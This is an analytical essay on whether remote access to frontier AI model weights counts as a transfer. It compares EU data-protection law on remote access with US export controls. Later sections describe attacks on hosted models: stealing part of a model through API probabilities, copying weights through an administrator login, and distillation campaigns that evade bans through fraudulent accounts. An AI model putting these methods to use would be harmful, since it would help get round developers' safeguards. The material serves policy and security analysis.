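# Should remote access to frontier AI model weights count as a transfer?

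## Model weights, hosted models and two laws about crossing borders

People in one country can work with a frontier AI model on a computer in another, which raises the legal question of whether remote access to the model's weights counts as a transfer. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their developers often keep the weights on guarded machines and let employees, contractors and customers reach those machines over a network, sometimes from abroad, so the weights themselves may never leave the building. European regulators have dealt with a similar situation with personal data, and they hold that letting someone abroad view a record can be a transfer of it, wherever the record is stored. This position, called the remote-access rule here, is one possible test for access to AI models. American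 export control has a different purpose and uses different terms and distinctions.

### Weights and copies

The software that runs a language model cuts text into short fragments called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a long series of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication. If *x* is the list coming in and *W* is a table of weights, the layer computes *Wx* and then applies some simpler steps to the result. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

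Training sets the values in *W*. A program gives the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights account for most of the difference between a capable model and a useless one of the same design. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI".

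The result is a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. That fits on a drive the size of a paperback and would take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Anyone with a full copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose.

Nobody can reliably recall such a copy. It works as well as the original and needs no connection to the developer, so the developer cannot turn it off. Its holder can also make more copies, so a court could order a known holder to delete the file but would have trouble establishing that no other copy existed.

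Developers avoid this problem by keeping a model hosted. A hosted model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud provider controls. Users send inputs and receive outputs through a chat window or through their own programs (API access), without getting a copy of the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control from then on.

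On Friday 12 June 2026, the US company Anthropic withdrew two hosted models from every customer in the world under an order from the Commerce Department. The next day, as the legal affairs site Lawfare recounts, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that any enterprise can download and run on its own hardware. Z.ai could not withdraw GLM-5.2 in the same way, because taking down the download page would not stop copies that people had already saved from running.

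Safeguards also differ between the two cases. Some are in the weights themselves, because training can teach a model to refuse some requests. The rest are outside the weights and include filters on inputs and outputs, account checks, and logs. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of the developer's outside safeguards and can try to train the refusals away. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, opponents of open release fear that any safeguards a proprietary system has will disappear once its weights are public.

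The contrast is less clean than this suggests. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that fine-tuning can strip safety features from closed models too. Its author also disagrees with the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate users. The author compares this argument to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. They disagree about whether a ban could still do some good, but neither thinks a developer can recall copies of published weights.

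"Hosted" and "open-weight" describe how a model is made available, and one model can be both. A cloud company may host a model whose weights are also free to download. Besides customers and downloaders, some engineers have access to a model because they maintain the servers. An engineer with an administrator's account may be able to read the weights, copy them or run computations on them directly, and any of these abilities amounts to weight access. Most of the legal difficulty concerns this kind of access, which is far greater than a customer's but may fall short of having a full copy of the weights.

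### A law for people and a law for states

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, protects people's personal data, which means any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. This can include a delivery address or a customer number. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. For example, if a shop in Vienna keeps its customer list in a database run by another firm, the shop is the controller and the firm is the processor.

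Chapter V of the GDPR governs transfers of personal data to third countries, meaning those outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but does not define "transfer". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, tried to supply a definition in its *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023), which also name the two parties. The exporter is the controller or processor that sends the data or makes them available. The importer is a different controller or processor, in a third country, that receives the data or gains access to them.

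Chapter V of the GDPR is meant to preserve the protection that personal data would otherwise partly lose when it leaves the Union. Inside the Union, a customer is protected by the GDPR, other European and national law, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, with regulators and courts that can act against the company. The EDPB warns that a government abroad may demand data beyond what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and that the customer may struggle to obtain redress.

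The exporter mostly decides whether a particular transfer may go ahead. If the European Commission has found that a country protects data adequately, the exporter may send data there without further authorisation. If it has not, the exporter must put a safeguard in place. It can use the Commission's standard contract clauses without asking a regulator to approve the individual transfer, but it needs approval before relying on clauses it drafted itself. There are also a few exceptions for special situations, such as when the person concerned explicitly consents. When public authorities give approval in advance, they therefore mainly approve countries and standard documents rather than individual transfers. A regulator usually looks at the particular case afterwards, perhaps because somebody has complained.

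Regulators can fine an organisation for transferring data without meeting these conditions, whether or not the transfer harms anyone. The European Union caps the fine at €20 million or, for a business, 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Regulators consider any damage to the people concerned when deciding whether to fine and how much, and anyone who suffered damage can claim compensation separately.

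Export controls protect a state from what others could do with its technology. Many countries have them, but the American controls bear most directly on frontier models because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are US companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Its main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to its regulations, lists national security, foreign policy and the non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction among the controls' purposes. It describes some controls as restricting access by countries or persons that might put an item to "uses inimical to U.S. interests".

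A licence is the bureau's permission for an export or another regulated activity. BIS notes that only a relatively small percentage of exports require one. Many products are not on its control list, others need a licence for only a few countries, and standing exceptions cover some of the rest. As in data protection, the exporter first judges for itself whether it needs a licence, by classifying its product and looking up the destination. Unlike in data protection, an exporter that needs one must then apply to the government and wait for permission before it acts. The department can also write privately to a single company to tell it that a certain activity now needs a licence. Just Security describes these "is-informed" letters as a fairly regular tool for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

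An exporter can be penalized for exporting without the required authorization, regardless of what the recipient later does with the item. The penalties can be criminal as well as civil. The Miami Herald reported that the department threatened Anthropic with both in a June 2026 letter if it failed to comply.

Two of the American terms can confuse readers used to the GDPR. BIS's *Part 772*, the bureau's list of definitions, defines an exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of an item out of the country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, and the term also covers foreign governments and companies organised abroad. The second definition matters because showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, or explaining it aloud,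 is a deemed export, so explaining it to a French engineer working in California may count as one. The EDPB's test depends on where the importer is, regardless of nationality.

The two laws' different purposes also affect who can waive the protection. A customer can consent to a risky transfer of her own data because data protection law exists to protect her. Export control protects the state, so a developer and a foreign customer who both agree to an arrangement may still need the state's permission.

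### Three things "transfer" might mean

Suppose that an engineer in Bengaluru works for an Indian support firm. She views a customer record on a European company's server in Frankfurt to find out why an order failed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats remote access of this kind as a transfer to a third country, even though the database stays in Frankfurt. She then logs in to a different server, which holds the weights of a frontier model, to find out why the model has been running slowly. The weights also stay where they are. Has their owner transferred them to India?

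The GDPR governs personal data, so it does not by itself settle the afternoon's case. Whether some weights contain personal data memorised from the training text is a separate dispute. Whether lawmakers or regulators dealing with AI should borrow the European test depends largely on what they want "transfer" to cover.

"Transfer" might mean that a copy moves, as when the engineer downloads the file and a second set of weights exists in Bengaluru. This is the ordinary sense of the word, and the one that fits the worry about recall.

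Transfer might mean that someone across the border can read the thing, even if no lasting copy crosses. The remote-access rule uses this sense, and American law has something close to it in the deemed export, where showing or telling is enough. Reading a customer record is much the same as copying it, because an engineer who has seen an address can write it down. But at a thousand numbers per screen and one screen a second, she would need about 32 years to look through a trillion model weights, and would understand almost nothing at the end. A program that can read the weights can also copy them, unless something stops it from sending them out.

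The word might also mean that a person abroad can use the thing. This adds little for the customer record, since people mostly use a record by reading it, but for a model it may be what matters most. A customer with a chat window can have the model write software or explain a piece of chemistry without seeing the weights, and an engineer with the right account can do the same with fewer filters. Just Security has called model outputs a distinct national security problem that persists whatever restrictions a government places on weights. It has also argued that existing export rules suit this problem badly because their drafters had in mind discrete transfers of static information between known parties.

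American regulations use "transfer (in-country)" for a change of user or use within one foreign country. Their broader terms are "export", for sending an item abroad, and "release", for revealing technology or source code to a foreign person. A European and an American lawyer could therefore agree on what the engineer did and still disagree about whether it was a transfer.

The question became practical in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's hosted models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, said it was novel to treat access as an export. The department has since withdrawn the order. In November, another US rule addressed remote access to rented computing power.

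## When viewing personal data from abroad is a transfer

Whether the support engineer in Bengaluru receives a transfer when she opens a customer record in Frankfurt depends on the EDPB's guidelines. The EDPB put a first version out for public consultation in November 2021 and adopted the final one in February 2023. It conceded that the lack of a definition in the GDPR causes legal uncertainty, and asked the European Commission to look at the problem when it next reviewed the GDPR. In the meantime it set three criteria, and a transfer has to meet all of them:

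1. The exporter, a controller or processor, is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the data to a different controller or processor (the importer), or makes them available to it in some other way.
3. The importer is in a third country, even if the GDPR applies to the importer as well.

The test applies to a particular operation rather than a company as a whole, and the exporter does not have to be in Europe. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company outside the EEA runs a clothing website aimed at European customers, so the GDPR covers its handling of an Italian customer's order. If the company hires another firm outside the EEA to process the order, it makes a transfer to that firm, even if both firms are in the same country. A European processor can also make a transfer by returning data to the foreign client that supplied them, even if none of the people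 concerned is in the EU. Both cases are transfers because a separate party outside the EEA's legal system gets the data.

Under the GDPR, the EDPB issues guidelines so that national authorities apply the law consistently, but these guidelines do not bind courts. A company that ignores them can expect its regulator to act against it, but it can then argue in court that the regulators have misread the law. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has final authority over what the law means. The EDPB called the case law on transfers limited, and the example it cited is a judgment in which the Court found no transfer.

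### Making data available

The EDPB treats remote access as a transfer because an exporter can make data available without sending a file. The exporter can do this by creating an account for the importer, giving an existing account new access rights, accepting a request for remote access, or supplying the password to a file. Remote access from a third country counts even if the data is only displayed on a screen, for example while an outside technician provides support, troubleshoots or administers a system. In the EDPB's example, European clients make transfers to a support company with no office in the EU when it views data stored in the EU. The EDPB had taken the same view in earlier recommendations on safeguards.

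To show the engineer a customer's address, the Frankfurt server has to send her computer either the characters or a picture of them. The original stays in Frankfurt, but a copy of whatever she reads reaches India, so it is slightly misleading to say that the data never leave the server. For personal data, the rule therefore needs only a small stretch of the ordinary meaning of "transfer". It needs a larger one for model weights, because an engineer who remotely runs a model on a server in Frankfurt may get back only a one-line message that the job has finished, without any part of the weights crossing the border.

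An account that nobody uses is a harder case. Suppose the European company activates the engineer's account while she is on leave until the end of the month. Going by the EDPB's list, the company has probably already made a transfer, because the exporter creates the account and grants the rights, and has done both before anyone reads a record. This reading also suits the purpose of the rules, since an exporter has to arrange safeguards before anyone abroad can see the data and may not know when someone will first look.

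However, the EDPB did not explicitly say that an unused account is enough, and in its support example the foreign company is looking at the data. A company could cite that example to argue that no transfer happens until somebody logs in. The argument is weak because it would let the importer decide when the exporter's duties begin.

The possibility that someone abroad will later obtain personal data is not itself a transfer. The EDPB describes a Danish company that hires a processor in the EU whose parent company is in a third country. The processor keeps the data in the EU and nobody outside has access, but it is subject to the third country's law, so an authority there may demand the data. Hiring this processor is not a transfer, but if the processor complies with a demand, that disclosure is. The Danish company must still consider this risk before it signs the contract, because the GDPR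 lets it use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

The EDPB distinguishes between a working login and exposure to foreign law, but some arrangements fall between the two. An administrator at the foreign parent may have no account on the subsidiary's database but be able to create one in a minute. The Danish example does not settle this case, because in that example nobody outside the EU has access. A rule for model weights would have to settle it, since a developer may give few people standing access to the weights but allow somewhat more people to change who has access.

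### Employees, sister companies and customers

An employee who logs in to company databases while travelling abroad does not make a transfer. The EDPB's example is George, who works for a Polish company and goes to a third country for a meeting. While there, he uses the company's databases on his laptop to finish a memo. George is part of the controller rather than a separate recipient, so the Polish company is still the only party processing the data, and European regulators can enforce the GDPR against it. If George showed the data to another company there, or to a public authority, his employer would be making a transfer.

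George's trip may still put the data at risk, since officials in the country he visits could demand his password. The EDPB accepts this and says the company must consider conflicting laws and disproportionate government access as part of its general duties, including data security. The company may conclude that staff cannot take laptops to certain countries, or even that doing the work there would be unlawful although no transfer takes place.

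The example is a business trip, but its reasoning does not depend on how long George stays. If the European company employed the engineer in Bengaluru directly, her access would apparently not be a transfer, whereas the same access is a transfer when she works for the Indian support firm. In both cases she sees the same records, and the same Indian authorities could put pressure on her. The requirement of a separate recipient therefore reflects who is responsible for the data more closely than it reflects the danger from a foreign government. That is defensible in a law with other duties that apply when there is no transfer, but a rule that borrowed only the transfer test, for model weights or anything else, would lack those duties.

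Companies in the same group can be separate recipients. The EDPB gives the example of an Irish subsidiary that sends its employees' data to its parent's central personnel database in a third country. The subsidiary is the controller because it is the employer, and the parent is its processor, so the subsidiary makes a transfer. Multinationals also cannot treat access by group staff abroad as purely internal. In 2025, Ireland's regulator penalised TikTok over access by group staff in China to European users' data.

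A person who gives a company her own data makes no transfer either, because she is not acting as a controller or a processor. The EDPB gives the example of Maria, who lives in Italy and books a room in New York. If she books on the hotel's own website, and the hotel does not target people in Europe, there is no transfer and the GDPR does not apply. If she books through a travel agency in the EEA, the agency makes a transfer when it passes her details to the hotel. The hotel receives much the same information both times, but only the second booking involves an exporter, the agency. The EDPB regards data passed through cookies as coming from the website's operator rather than the visitor, so the reasoning in Maria's case does not cover them.

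By the same reasoning, someone who types her own medical history into a foreign company's chatbot makes no transfer, but her doctor's practice probably makes one if it pastes in the same history.

### Web pages open to the world

The leading judgment, the Court of Justice's *Lindqvist* (2003), concerned a parish website in Sweden. At the end of 1998, Bodil Lindqvist, who prepared people for confirmation in the parish, put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. The pages included some full names and telephone numbers, and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot. A district court fined Lindqvist 4,000 kronor on charges that included transferring personal data to third countries without authorisation. On appeal, a Swedish court asked the Court of Justice whether putting data on a page that people abroad could open was a transfer.

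The British government argued that the rules covered transferring data to third countries, not making data accessible from them. The Dutch government argued that a transfer had to be intentional. The Court of Justice found that Mrs Lindqvist had made no transfer, but on narrower grounds than the British government's. Her pages were not sent to anyone automatically. Readers had to look for them, and the data then reached those readers through the hosting company's computers rather than directly from her. The EU's 1995 data protection directive, then in force, had no provisions on internet use, and the Court would not presume that its drafters had meant to cover someone who loaded data onto a web page.

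The Court of Justice also reasoned that if such a page were a transfer, it would be a transfer to every country with internet access, and the special rules for transfers would become general rules for the internet. If the Commission then found that even one country gave inadequate protection, member states would have to stop anyone from putting personal data online. Because the Court decided that there was no transfer, it saw no need to ask whether anyone abroad had opened the pages, so the judgment does not help decide the case of the unused account.

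*Lindqvist* and the EDPB's guidelines are compatible if publishing to everyone is treated differently from giving access to a chosen recipient. A company that opens an account for an Indian support firm knows who the importer is and where it is, and can require it to sign a contract. Counting that access as a transfer to India does not mean counting it as a transfer to every country. The Court of Justice also confined its answer to what Mrs Lindqvist had done and did not address the activities of hosting companies. The GDPR has since replaced the 1995 directive, so the argument that the drafters had not considered the internet no longer applies.

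Still, parts of the judgment fit poorly with the EDPB's position. Like a reader of the parish pages, the support engineer has to request the data, and a server sends it to her in response. The Court of Justice did not adopt the British argument, which would have ruled out the remote-access rule entirely, but it did not clearly reject it either. The GDPR, like the directive before it, leaves "transfer" undefined. A company with enough money at stake could reasonably bring the question before the Court again.

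### Moving the reader instead of the data

The case for the rule is that if only storing data abroad counted as a transfer, a company could avoid Chapter V by keeping its database in Frankfurt and hiring firms in a country with hardly any privacy law to handle its customer service, debt collection and analysis. Those firms would read the same records as if the company had shipped them the disks, and its customers would have no better chance of redress.

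An authority in the importer's country could also order the importer to log in and read out a record, and the disk's location would do little to protect the customer. The Court of Justice's *Schrems II* judgment of 2020 requires an exporter to stop the transfer if it cannot secure protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

In the public consultation, some respondents, particularly businesses, objected to counting a transfer when the importer already has to obey the GDPR. They argued that such an importer owes the same duties wherever it is, so a second set of conditions would add paperwork but little protection. Another problem was that the Commission had written its 2021 standard contract clauses for importers whose processing falls outside the GDPR. An exporter dealing with an importer covered by the GDPR could therefore have to provide safeguards without the usual contract for doing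 so.

The EDPB kept the criterion. It reasoned that a foreign importer may face conflicting laws and government demands even if the GDPR applies to it, and that European authorities may have trouble enforcing the GDPR against it. But it agreed that safeguards for these importers should address those risks rather than repeat the whole regulation, and noted that the Commission was preparing a separate set of clauses for them. Rüdiger and Adelberg (2023), writing for the law firm DLA Piper, observed that the core messages had not changed since the draft, although the EDPB now specified the criteria more concretely.

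The EDPB's argument is stronger when the concern is government access, because a promise to obey European law does not stop local police from demanding the data with a warrant. The objection is more persuasive when the importer is in a country whose authorities rarely make such demands, because the exporter may then be documenting a small risk.

### Can weights be personal data?

The GDPR's transfer rule is only an analogy for model weights unless they contain personal data. If they do, a European developer that gave an Indian contractor an administrator's account on its model servers would be making a transfer under current law. The exporter has to be subject to the GDPR for that operation, so an American developer would be making a transfer only if the GDPR covered its handling of the weights.

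Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), says that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Nobody disputes that a chatbot's answer can contain personal data, but there is disagreement about whether the file of weights does, since no one can simply look up a person's address in it.

The best-known argument that the weights file contains no personal data comes from *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI). It argues that a trained model contains statistical relations between tokens, which are only fragments of names, and no record about anybody. According to Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), the authority concluded that a chatbot might produce personal data even though the model behind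 it stores none.

The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch has summarised several consequences of Hamburg's view. People can demand access, correction or erasure for an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. A developer must obey the GDPR when it trains a model on personal data, but a breach at that stage does not automatically affect the later use of the model. On this view, an engineer abroad who opens the weights file sees no personal data, so there can be no transfer. Other authorities disagree with Hamburg.

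Hamburg's argument seems too broad, because it would also apply to an encrypted customer list, which contains no readable names but is still a customer list to anyone who has the key. The Swiss law firm VISCHER treats the prompt as the key. On this view, a model holds personal data if someone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that brings the data out, and one has to decide that for each application.

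The Board took a similar line in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It refused to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous. A developer that claims anonymity has to show that anyone is very unlikely to be able to extract personal data about people in the training text directly from the model, or to obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The developer has to take into account all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The Board added that authorities might reach different conclusions about a model open to the public and one that only a company's employees can use.

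On this approach, the kind of access affects the answer. A customer whose questions pass through the developer's filters may have almost no chance of getting a stranger's telephone number out of a model. Someone with access to the weights can run the model without the filters and try millions of prompts. A developer's claim that it discloses no personal data might therefore be true of its chat service but false of the weights.

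In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice (2025) considered data that one party could connect to people and another could not. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It pseudonymised the comments by replacing names with codes, then passed some of them to the advisory firm Deloitte. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, explains that Deloitte received 1,104 comments and that only the agency could match the codes to people. Some commenters complained that the agency had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, argued that pseudonymised data are always personal data because the information needed to identify people still exists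 somewhere.

The Court of Justice rejected that general claim. Pseudonymisation may prevent everyone except the controller from identifying a person, and the data may then not be personal for those others. Chiara adds that the risk of identification has to be insignificant, for example because identification is prohibited by law or impossible in practice. The agency still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and could still identify everyone. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR. The EDPB had supported the Supervisor, so the case also shows that the Court will depart from the regulators' reading of a basic term, and it could do the same with "transfer".

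The judgment suggests that the same weights file could be personal data for one party and not for another. The developer has the training text and knows what to ask the model for, while a contractor who only restarts the servers may have no realistic way of identifying anyone. It is unsettled whose point of view counts when the developer gives the contractor access. The Court took the controller's point of view for the duty to inform people, but it did not have to consider Chapter V. Chiara thinks it arguable that the controller's point of view also applies to a processor working on its behalf. That would make the contractor's access a transfer, which would fit the purpose of the rule, because a contractor with an administrator's account can do more than its job requires.

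Even if courts held that weights were personal data, the GDPR would protect the people whose details the model had memorised, not the people someone might use the model to harm. A developer that managed to remove personal details from the training text could give foreign contractors access to the weights without having to comply with Chapter V, even though the model might be just as good at writing malicious software. A developer that published its weights for anyone to download might also avoid Chapter V, if the Court extended *Lindqvist* from a private person's web page to a company's.

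The EU may change its definition of personal data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to Chiara, one amendment would write a version of the 2025 judgment into the GDPR. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. A new Article 41a would let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations. With these changes, a contractor could more easily argue that the weights it worked on were not personal data in its hands.

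Most member states wanted to delete both provisions, according to a 2026 note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, the body in which national governments negotiate. The note proposes a new Article 29a on pseudonymisation instead. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the position the Council agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition. The EDPB and the Supervisor had also opposed the Commission's change. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027. The Council and Parliament can begin negotiating a final text with the Commission only after that.

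The Council also wants to make it easier to train AI on personal data. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the new Article 88bis would presume companies to have a legitimate interest in almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI". Rudl notes that people would keep a right to object. Even a developer that had trained its model lawfully would still have to meet Chapter V's conditions for a transfer before giving a foreign contractor access to weights that contained personal data. Until the institutions agree on something else, the present definition applies, and developers have to judge model by model whether their weights fall under it.

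## What each kind of access to a model gives the person who has it

Access to a model can mean reading its weights, copying them, altering them or running them. The table below lists the main kinds of access from most to least extensive, with outside evaluators at the end because their access varies. The host is whoever runs the machines that hold the weights.

| Kind of access | Read | Copy | Change | Use | What the host can still do |
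|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded copy | All the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the host's filters | Nothing technical |
| Administrator's login | Up to all the weights, depending on the account | Yes, unless a control prevents it | Often | Often, without the filters | Log commands and close the account, but not recall a copy |
| Operating a foreign data centre that holds the weights | Depends on who has the encryption keys | Depends on the keys | Depends on the keys | Depends on the keys | Log its own software, and erase the weights while the connection works |
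| Fine-tuning through an API | Outputs | Outputs | The behaviour of a private version | Yes, usually through filters | Inspect the training examples, test the version and delete it |
| API that returns probabilities or internal values | Outputs and some of the numbers behind them | The same | Nothing | Yes, usually through filters | Log requests, withhold the numbers, close the account |
| Text-only API or chat | Text | Text | Nothing | Yes, usually through filters | Log requests, limit them, close the account |
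| Deep access for an evaluator | Varies by agreement | Varies | Varies | Often without the filters | Whatever the agreement and the set-up allow |

### From a full copy to a chat window

Someone who downloads a model with a trillion weights needs about eight high-end AI chips to hold them in memory, even at one byte per weight. The downloaded copy also gets none of the developer's later improvements. A developer can attach licence terms to a published model and sue someone who breaks them, but the developer has no logs that would show a breach.

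An administrator's login can give almost as much access as a full copy, depending on the account's permissions. The engineer in Bengaluru learns little about the model if she can only restart a stalled program, but she can send herself the weights if she can read any file on the machine. A trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, which take 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) to send at one gigabit per second. The host can log her commands, provided that she cannot edit the logs, and can close her account when it notices something odd, but if that is the next morning, she already has the file. Limits on outgoing data can make the copying far slower.

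She might also copy nothing and run the model on the host's chips, without the filters applied to customers. Closing her account then ends her use of the model, although she keeps the output she already has.

Developers sometimes place weights in a data centre abroad because customers are nearby or because chips and electricity are available there. The weights then cross the border while the developer's staff log in from home, which is the reverse of the engineer's situation. The data centre's operator gains some access. If the developer encrypts the disks and keeps the keys, the operator can unplug a machine or carry it away but cannot read the weights on its disks. The weights are more exposed while a machine is running, because ordinary chips need them unencrypted to compute with them. The developer can erase everything remotely, but only if nobody has cut the connection. The table ranks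 this arrangement below an administrator's login on the assumption that only the developer has the keys. If the operator has them too, its access is equivalent to a download.

A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API uploads examples, and the host trains a private version of the model on them and runs it for that customer. The customer never sees the weights but can change how the model behaves, which an engineer with a read-only account cannot do. The host can screen the examples for attempts to train away the model's refusals, and can delete the private version.

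Text-only access gives a customer the least. The host can read every request and reply, slow or ban the account, or withdraw the model from everybody, as Anthropic did in June. It can also decide how much of the model's text the customer sees. Many current models write long working notes, called reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary.

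Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or check a developer's safeguards, and their level of access varies. An evaluator who gets only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or has been trained to refuse. A developer may therefore give evaluators a version that does not refuse, turn off the filters, show them the model's full reasoning or let them fine-tune it. Some tests require the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it runs, and these tests usually have to run on the developer's machines or on a copy of the model. The host can limit access to named people and to a few weeks. Complete logging is more of a problem, because a developer that reads the evaluators' questions could train its next model to pass the test.

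An evaluator who can only exchange text with a version of the model that never refuses can get more dangerous help from it than a technician who maintains the disks holding the weights. How close someone is to the weights is therefore a fairly good guide to what they could take away, but a poor guide to what they could do with the model immediately.

### Why answers do not contain the weights

Text is a very slow way to move a file. If a model generates each token from a fixed vocabulary of about 130,000 entries, a token carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(130,000), or about 17 bits. Moving 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits would therefore take roughly 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens, or about 150 years in a single conversation at 100 tokens a second. Ordinary prose would take longer because it is so predictable that each token carries far fewer than 17 bits.

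Even this assumes that somebody has encoded the weights as text, and ordinary answers do not contain such an encoding. If a customer asks for the capital of France, the answer "Paris" does not reveal the value of any weight, and countless other sets of weights would have produced it.

An answer still rules out any set of weights that would not have produced it, and it rules out many more if the API also returns the probabilities behind the answer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to recover part of several commercial models through ordinary API access. They targeted the embedding projection layer, the last table of weights, which turns the model's internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For less than $20, they extracted the whole layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage.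 They recovered it "up to symmetries", meaning that they could not distinguish it from other tables that would give the same results if the earlier layers were altered to match.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports using API queries to find the exact length of the internal list of numbers that gpt-3.5-turbo converts into scores for each possible next token. It estimates that extracting the full layer that does this conversion would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

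The attack shows that an API said to give "no access to the weights" can still expose a small fraction of them. In a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, an internal list of 16,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, the last layer would contain about two billion weights, or 0.2 per cent of the total, which is far too few to run the model.

### Training on the answers

A competitor who cannot get a model's weights can use distillation, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. In the simplest version, the competitor collects many prompts, records the replies of the stronger model (the teacher), and trains its own model (the student) to predict those replies token by token. The student has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in size and design. The competitor can target particular skills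 by choosing the prompts.

The teacher model can also grade answers instead of writing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a rubric. DeepSeek could then use the grades in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

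Developers use distillation openly as well. CNAS notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image model into smaller ones with open weights, and that OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. Anthropic accepts that the method is legitimate and widespread, but objects when competitors use fraudulent accounts, break its terms of service and evade its ban on commercial access from China.

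OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such campaigns in 2026. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models, and that accounts linked to them had disguised the source of their requests, according to The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Google reported that one campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

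Anthropic gave the most detailed figures. On 23 February it attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and more than 13 million to a third Chinese company, MiniMax. It said the three companies had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The later figures are larger. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, for more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match, so a host that checked each account separately might see nothing wrong.

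Anthropic wrote about the subject again in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to ThePrint, the report describes attacks from seven laboratories based in China, the largest by Alibaba. *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives the report's new totals for two of the others: over 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about ten every second.

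At 1,000 tokens each, the 28.8 million replies attributed to Alibaba's operators would total about 29 billion tokens. That is around 6 per cent of the text needed to write out a trillion weights, but it is also a very large training set for distillation.

These campaigns qualify the table's point about closing accounts, because a host that closes an account may not be able to keep out the person behind it. Anthropic describes resellers that spread traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms and replace each account that it bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. A host has a better chance of detecting a pattern across accounts, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic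 to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

Some distillers may not need an account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a company can buy conversations that other people have had with a model, and that developers find this harder to stop than direct attacks. The buyer gets material to train a substitute without ever having had access to the model, so a rule about access would have to cover the seller.

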